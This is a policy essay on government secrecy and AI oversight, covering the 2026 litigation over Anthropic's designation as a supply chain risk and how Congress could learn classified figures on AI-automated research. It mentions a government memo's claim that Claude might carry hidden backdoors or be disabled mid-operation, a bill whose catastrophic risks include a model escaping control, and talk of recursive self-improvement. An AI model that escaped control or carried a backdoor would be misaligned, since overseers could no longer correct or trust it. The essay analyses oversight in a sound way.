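Inventors' two main remedies are to appeal to the secretary of commerce and to ask for compensation from the agency that wanted the secrecy. If they reject the agency's offer, they can take up to 75 percent of it and sue for the rest of what they believe they are owed. They must prove what they lost, which is difficult when they have never been allowed to sell the invention.

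Courts have at least kept that route open. Otto Halpern, a physicist, invented a way to hide objects from radar and sued for compensation while his invention was still under a secrecy order. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, although Congress had agreed in advance to pay for the secrecy. In 1958, five years after *Reynolds*, a federal appeals court held that Congress had promised inventors the right to sue and could not have meant the privilege to make that right worthless. The court allowed a closed trial if the judge could hold one without serious risk of a leak, which is close to what Judge Kirkpatrick had wanted for the B-29 widows.

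Publicity has sometimes worked faster than a lawsuit. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device. He and his university protested in public, and the government lifted the order within months.

The law would cover little frontier AI research, because it applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not submit it to the Patent Office.

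### The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In 2026 the government used procurement law against Anthropic, an AI company whose model, Claude, American defense and intelligence agencies had been using since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either use.

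On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as dangerous to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

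Congress had created this power in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for those systems, but not forbid contractors to deal with the supplier elsewhere. Hegseth also relied on a 2018 law that sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9.

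| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the government's actions | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Latest known status | Appeal from the March ruling still open in October | Request for rehearing pending on November 20 |

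The D.C. Circuit based its April order on the balance of harms. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of military AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

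### Judge Lin and the four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, looked more closely at the government's reasons. Both sides asked her to decide without a trial, and she heard arguments in late July (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

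Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors." Anthropic answered in sworn statements that once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An update requires a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. The government did not rebut this evidence, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

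Unlike the B-29 widows, who had no way to contradict the Air Force about its own equipment, Anthropic could contradict the department because it had built the technology. Lin therefore did not need to be an expert to see that the central technical claim had failed. But she depended on the company for most of the technical facts, which is safe only if the other side has the knowledge and the motive to challenge them.

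The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violated the 2010 statute and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a contract. National security, she wrote, was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics." She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

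The case also exposed a failure in congressional notification. The 2010 law, as published by GovInfo, requires the secretary to send the relevant committees a notice that discusses less intrusive measures and explains why they would not work. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but Lin found no such discussion in his letters. A committee could have objected to the omission in March, but instead it became part of Lin's findings in August because a company had sued.

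### Secret evidence in the two courts

Nothing public indicates that the government relied on classified evidence in either court. Lin described Michael's memorandum as the government's entire rationale, so a secret one is unlikely. Clearinghouse's docket for the D.C. Circuit case, which runs through August 26, lists no filing labeled classified, sealed or ex parte. That is good evidence that there was none, though not proof, because such a filing might not carry an obvious label.

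Under the judicial review provisions for the 2018 statute, the government gives the company the unclassified part of its record and submits classified information only to the judges, who read it in private (GovInfo). The court must keep this material under seal, can never release it to the company, and must return the record to the government afterward (FindLaw). The judges can look for support for the government's action in both the classified information and the ordinary record (vLex, *41 U.S.C. § 1327 Judicial Review Procedures*).

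This could hurt a company more than the state secrets privilege, which normally just removes the evidence from the case. Under the 2018 law, the judges see the secret, which is an improvement on *Reynolds*, but they can also rule against a company because of evidence it has never read. If Michael's claim about backdoors had been in a classified annex, Anthropic might not have known that it needed to answer it. Under the 2010 law, if the secretary limits disclosure of his reasons, a company cannot challenge that action through a bid protest, the usual procedure for disputing a contract award.

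### The September ruling and the appeals

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law to mean that a supplier can "manipulate" a system simply by controlling how it operates, even without a hidden or hostile purpose. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department found unreasonable.

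*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign spying into a tool for forcing contract terms on suppliers. The concern is fair, since many AI companies restrict how customers may use their models. The government also has a serious point. A military that depends on a product in wartime has good reason to avoid a supplier that claims some control over how it is used, even if the supplier is honest about it. But the department could buy from someone else, and it is less clear why it needed a law about sabotage.

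The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years and still received a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department moved against the company only when negotiations failed. This timeline is persuasive about what triggered the decision, but it does not explain why Michael, in his memorandum, counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk.

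On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

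The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal from Lin's March order to wait for the D.C. ruling. That appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the rulings leave Anthropic excluded under the 2018 law, but Lin's decision prevents Hegseth from forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

### The export directive of June 2026

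On June 12, while both lawsuits were in progress, the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against two Anthropic models and gave the company ninety minutes to comply. Nobody can prepare a serious legal challenge in that time, so a company in this position has to comply before suing. The department withdrew the directive on June 30.

Eighteen days is also very little time for a court to act. Lin had moved quickly in March, but she took seventeen days to issue her first injunction and delayed its effect for another week so the government could appeal. On the same schedule, the Commerce Department would have withdrawn its directive before an injunction took effect.

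An Anthropic customer sued over the directive in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. A customer that loses a service it relies on can point to a direct injury, which the taxpayer in *United States v. Richardson* could not. But export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions made under it from the law ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies. Lin had used that law to set aside much of what Hegseth did. Constitutional claims remain possible, but they are harder to win.

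The government can also end a case before a judge rules on it by withdrawing the order, because courts generally do not decide disputes that are over. Withdrawal does not always end the case, however. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that taking a man off the No Fly List did not end his lawsuit when officials might put him back on it. A company or customer could make the same argument about a directive that the Commerce Department remains free to reissue.

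### Companies that agree to secrecy

Anthropic had unusual advantages as a plaintiff. It could afford two lawsuits at once, and it had supporting briefs in the D.C. Circuit from trade groups, retired officers, 149 former judges and employees of its competitors. It also knew what the government had done, because Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media. A small company that received the same demand in a classified letter might reasonably decide to comply.

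A company that agrees to secrecy has no reason to sue. It might accept a contract that classifies its results, or limit a release because officials asked, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. In either case there may be no order for a judge to review. An outsider could argue that officials had coerced the company, but would have to prove it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed the government for platforms' decisions to remove posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that official pressure caused their own injuries. Those users had thousands of pages of emails as evidence, while the customers of a lab with a classified contract would have almost none.

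Employees may know more, but they can sign away much of their right to speak. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the agency review he had promised to obtain. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. An AI researcher who signs a similar agreement to work on a classified project would be in a much weaker position than Morland, who had promised the government nothing.

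A company with the money and lawyers to sue may still not do so. The telegraph companies in Project SHAMROCK had both, and they cooperated for thirty years without telling their customers.

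## What overseers would need if automated AI research were classified

The leading AI labs now use AI systems to do much of the work of building better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research they have automated, but no federal law requires them to, and a government contract could let officials classify those figures. Congress would then learn them only if someone chose, or was required, to disclose them to it.

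### A hypothetical classified figure

Suppose that in March 2027 a company tells the National Security Agency (NSA) that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now do most of its research. The NSA tests the company's models under a contract that gives the government control over whatever the company reports. Officials decide that a rival state could use this information to judge how far ahead American labs are, and they classify it as Top Secret. The company does not object, because it does not want its competitors to know.

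Several laws require the executive branch to tell Congress about secret activities. None clearly requires anyone to pass on this figure.

| Duty or power | Who would hear | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on intelligence activities | Both intelligence committees | Unclear, because the NSA could call this product testing |
| Covert action findings | The same committees, or the Gang of Eight | No, because nobody is secretly influencing events abroad |
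| Special access program reports | The defense committees | Only if officials create such a program |
| Defense budget requests | The defense committees | Only to the testing contract |
| Government audits | The committee that asked for the audit | Only to the testing contract |
| Intelligence whistleblower complaints | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Only if the complaint concerns an intelligence activity |

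The intelligence committees have the best claim to the figure, since agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But that duty may not cover the figure, because a company volunteered it to the NSA to describe its own productivity. If NSA analysts later used the figure to compare American and Chinese labs, the comparison would probably count as intelligence, and the committees could ask for it if they knew it existed.

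Officials can mark the figure Top Secret and limit it to a short list of readers without creating a special access program. If they did create one, the defense committees would get 30 days' notice and later an annual report with a brief description and the cost. The cost might be only a few salaries, which would make the program look minor compared with a satellite program. The annual report is due by March 1, so a program that began later in March 2027 would first appear in the 2028 report.

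The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine what the NSA paid for testing, but the company paid for the research. A company employee who thought Congress should know might not qualify for the intelligence whistleblower process. The law behind that process covers only intelligence activities, and the Justice Department cited that limit in 2019 to justify withholding the Ukraine complaint from Congress.

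A listed company must normally disclose developments that matter to shareholders, but securities rules keep classified information out of company filings. Investors might therefore not learn about classified AI research from the filings of a company like Anthropic, which recently sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

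Officials could still brief Congress voluntarily, but they could brief only the leaders of the president's party, as the Trump administration did before it bombed Iran in 2025.

### What "most of its research" could mean

A legislator who was told how much of a lab's work AI agents do would need to ask how that share was measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Measured by running time, agents were already doing most of the work at OpenAI, but running time does not measure output, since an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

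Using a different measure, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

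Agents have a much smaller role in setting the direction of research. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. The phrase "most of our research" could therefore describe either OpenAI today or a company with almost no human researchers.

Success rates are more informative than running time. In a November update, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they assigned, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better suited to the agents.

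The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A committee that heard only the 46 percent figure would not know which parts of the research still depended on people.

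### What the public would lose

Outsiders cannot work out these numbers for themselves, because that takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public tests of AI models do not measure how much the models speed up AI development. By contrast, Howard Morland pieced together the design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, and amateur observers tracked a stealth satellite.

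Independent researchers have already corrected or challenged companies' claims about automated AI research. In May, METR (2026), the nonprofit that also analyzed the Hugging Face attack, found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the size and wording of a staff survey. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

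Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. If that is right, Anthropic was much closer to doubling its rate of progress than its own estimate implied.

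In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Within days, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argued that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

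Other evidence points to a slower pace. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff judged none of the results useful. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If the figures were secret, a few officials would have to choose between these readings without hearing from most of the people who understand the evidence.

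### Why the usual controls fit badly

Congress funds secret programs and can sometimes end one by leaving it out of a spending bill, although it has often had trouble cutting off the money. Customers and investors pay for most AI research, so the research would continue even if Congress canceled the government's contracts with a company. To stop it, Congress would have to pass a law, which requires both chambers and usually the president's signature.

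The technology also changes faster than the budget. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between annual budgets. By comparison, the Senate Intelligence Committee spent about seven years trying to cancel the Misty satellite program.

The officials briefing Congress would also know less than the company. In 1944, the War Department briefed congressional leaders on an atomic bomb project it ran itself, but the NSA would be repeating what a company had told it. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its best estimate just short of double in a private version of the report and considered it plausible that it had already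 passed double. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But an official who had only the public version could brief Congress honestly and still give it the wrong impression.

Even a successful restriction on one model may only shift work to others. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for one type of training and experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Overseers who saw only the Astra figure would have greatly overestimated how much OpenAI had slowed down.

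### The bills before Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send the Commerce Department, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

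The bill would not require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI agents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A company could conclude that faster research posed no such risk and leave it out of its reports.

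Congress would receive less information than the department. Starting no later than January 2028, it would get an annual report on safety incidents that omitted company names and anything that could compromise national security. Agents doing most of a company's research would not count as a safety incident, so in the March 2027 case Congress would still not learn how much of the research agents were doing.

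The FRONTIER Act does more in an emergency. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, the secretary would have to send the order and the reasons for it to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, with a classified annex if necessary. The act would not require the secretary to notify the intelligence committees, which have more experience with secrets.

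A court could review a final order but generally not a provisional one, which could last up to 45 days. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent officials from citing such a risk to issue another directive like the one that gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, partly in classified settings, and would forbid developers to release a model without taking part in the testing. But a company can automate its research with models it never releases. Daniel Ho of Stanford has cautioned that testing before release "is not enough," according to Biometric Update, and wants developers to report harmful events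 as well.

A committee that wanted companies to report research automation could try to add the requirement to the annual defense or intelligence authorization bill. Those bills have a better chance of passing than most stand-alone AI bills.

### Committees, staff and inspectors general

The most direct remedy is a law requiring the NSA and the Commerce Department to keep named committees informed about research automation, and requiring companies to report it to the government. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August called for a statute on evaluating frontier models, but not specifically for these reporting requirements. A general duty to inform may not be enough. From 1946, the law entitled the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to be kept informed, but in January 1949 its chairman still did not know the size of the nuclear arsenal.

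A law could instead set a threshold and a deadline, such as requiring a report within 30 days after a company finds that AI agents lead half of its research. Congress would have to define "lead," and the definition would need regular updates because companies might adjust their measurements to stay below the threshold.

The committees would also need cleared aides who could interpret the reports. An aide would have to recognize, for example, that a small survey of a company's own staff proves little. Many people with this expertise work for the labs, which pay far more than Congress, and an aide who hopes to join one may avoid awkward questions. Borrowing cleared researchers from universities for a year or two would help, although they may have ties to the labs too.

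Inspectors general can demand documents from their own agencies and report what they find, as five of them did on the President's Surveillance Program. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency had accurately passed on what a company told it. But inspectors general have no broad authority over a private company's research.

### Outside advocates, time limits and public summaries

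Congress could extend the surveillance court's use of outside lawyers to disputes over AI secrets, and give each lawyer a technical adviser. These lawyers would be most useful when the company and the government both want to hide something, but in those cases neither has a reason to go to court. The law would therefore have to let the outside lawyers start a case themselves, perhaps by challenging the classification.

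Time limits on secrecy would apply even if no one sued. Under the usual ten-year limit, a figure on research automation from March 2027 could stay secret until 2037. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about nine years earlier. Congress could require officials to release such figures after six months unless a senior official explained in writing why releasing them would still be dangerous. The rules for the Gang of Eight already require a similar explanation every 180 days.

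Officials might renew the secrecy out of habit. Even after it expired, the company could claim that the figure was confidential business information, so the law would also have to require publication.

OpenAI has proposed that companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. They could do this fairly easily while keeping their methods secret, because they can publish a percentage without revealing how to build an agent. But a short public summary can leave a different impression from the full private report, as Anthropic's did in August. A common definition would help, as would an outsider who certified that the public and private versions agreed.

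### Assessors inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

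Anthropic let METR publish the overall conclusions of its November assessment but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers know in general terms what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

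Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to the company and powerless if Anthropic withdraws its access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some lab staff. These are real conflicts, but METR's criticism in May suggests that they have not stopped it from speaking out. Its dependence on Anthropic for access is harder to dismiss, because a company is most likely to withdraw access when the findings are bad.

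The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records, including those about internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months. The House of Representatives text requires it to send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could redact the public version but not the government's.

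If officials classified the evidence, the assessors would need security clearances, which the government can refuse or revoke. The assessors might not be able to disclose that something was missing. A law could protect them by letting them report directly to named committees without permission from the company or the agency.

### Could secret oversight be enough?

A defender of secret oversight could say that the public rarely does the checking anyway. A fairly small group of specialists has produced much of the useful criticism of the labs' figures, and the government could give them clearances. The privacy board used secret files to show that the phone records program had achieved very little. Jack Goldsmith, Patrick Philbin and Judge Reggie Walton all forced changes to secret surveillance before anything leaked.

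A small committee with current figures, expert staff and the power to order a pause might act within days, and it could do so without revealing to China how fast American labs were moving. That would be far better oversight than Congress had of the atomic bomb or the phone records program.

The privacy board issued its findings, and Congress decided to end the collection of phone records, only after the program had leaked. How fast to automate AI research also affects people's jobs, their safety and how much power a few companies will have. It is therefore not a purely technical question, and experts have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

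A legislator who wanted a pause would face companies that knew the secret and had money at stake, while the workers, scientists and voters who might support a pause would not know there was anything to argue about. Jay Rockefeller had this problem with Misty, where delay mostly cost money. If AI systems began designing their successors, the results could be much harder to reverse by the time voters learned of them.

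There are good reasons to keep training methods and security arrangements secret, and cleared experts can check them in private. The case for hiding how much of the research AI agents do is weak. OpenAI published its figures on this despite commercial reasons to hide them, although it may also have wanted to impress investors. That is decent evidence that the government could release similar figures without much harm.
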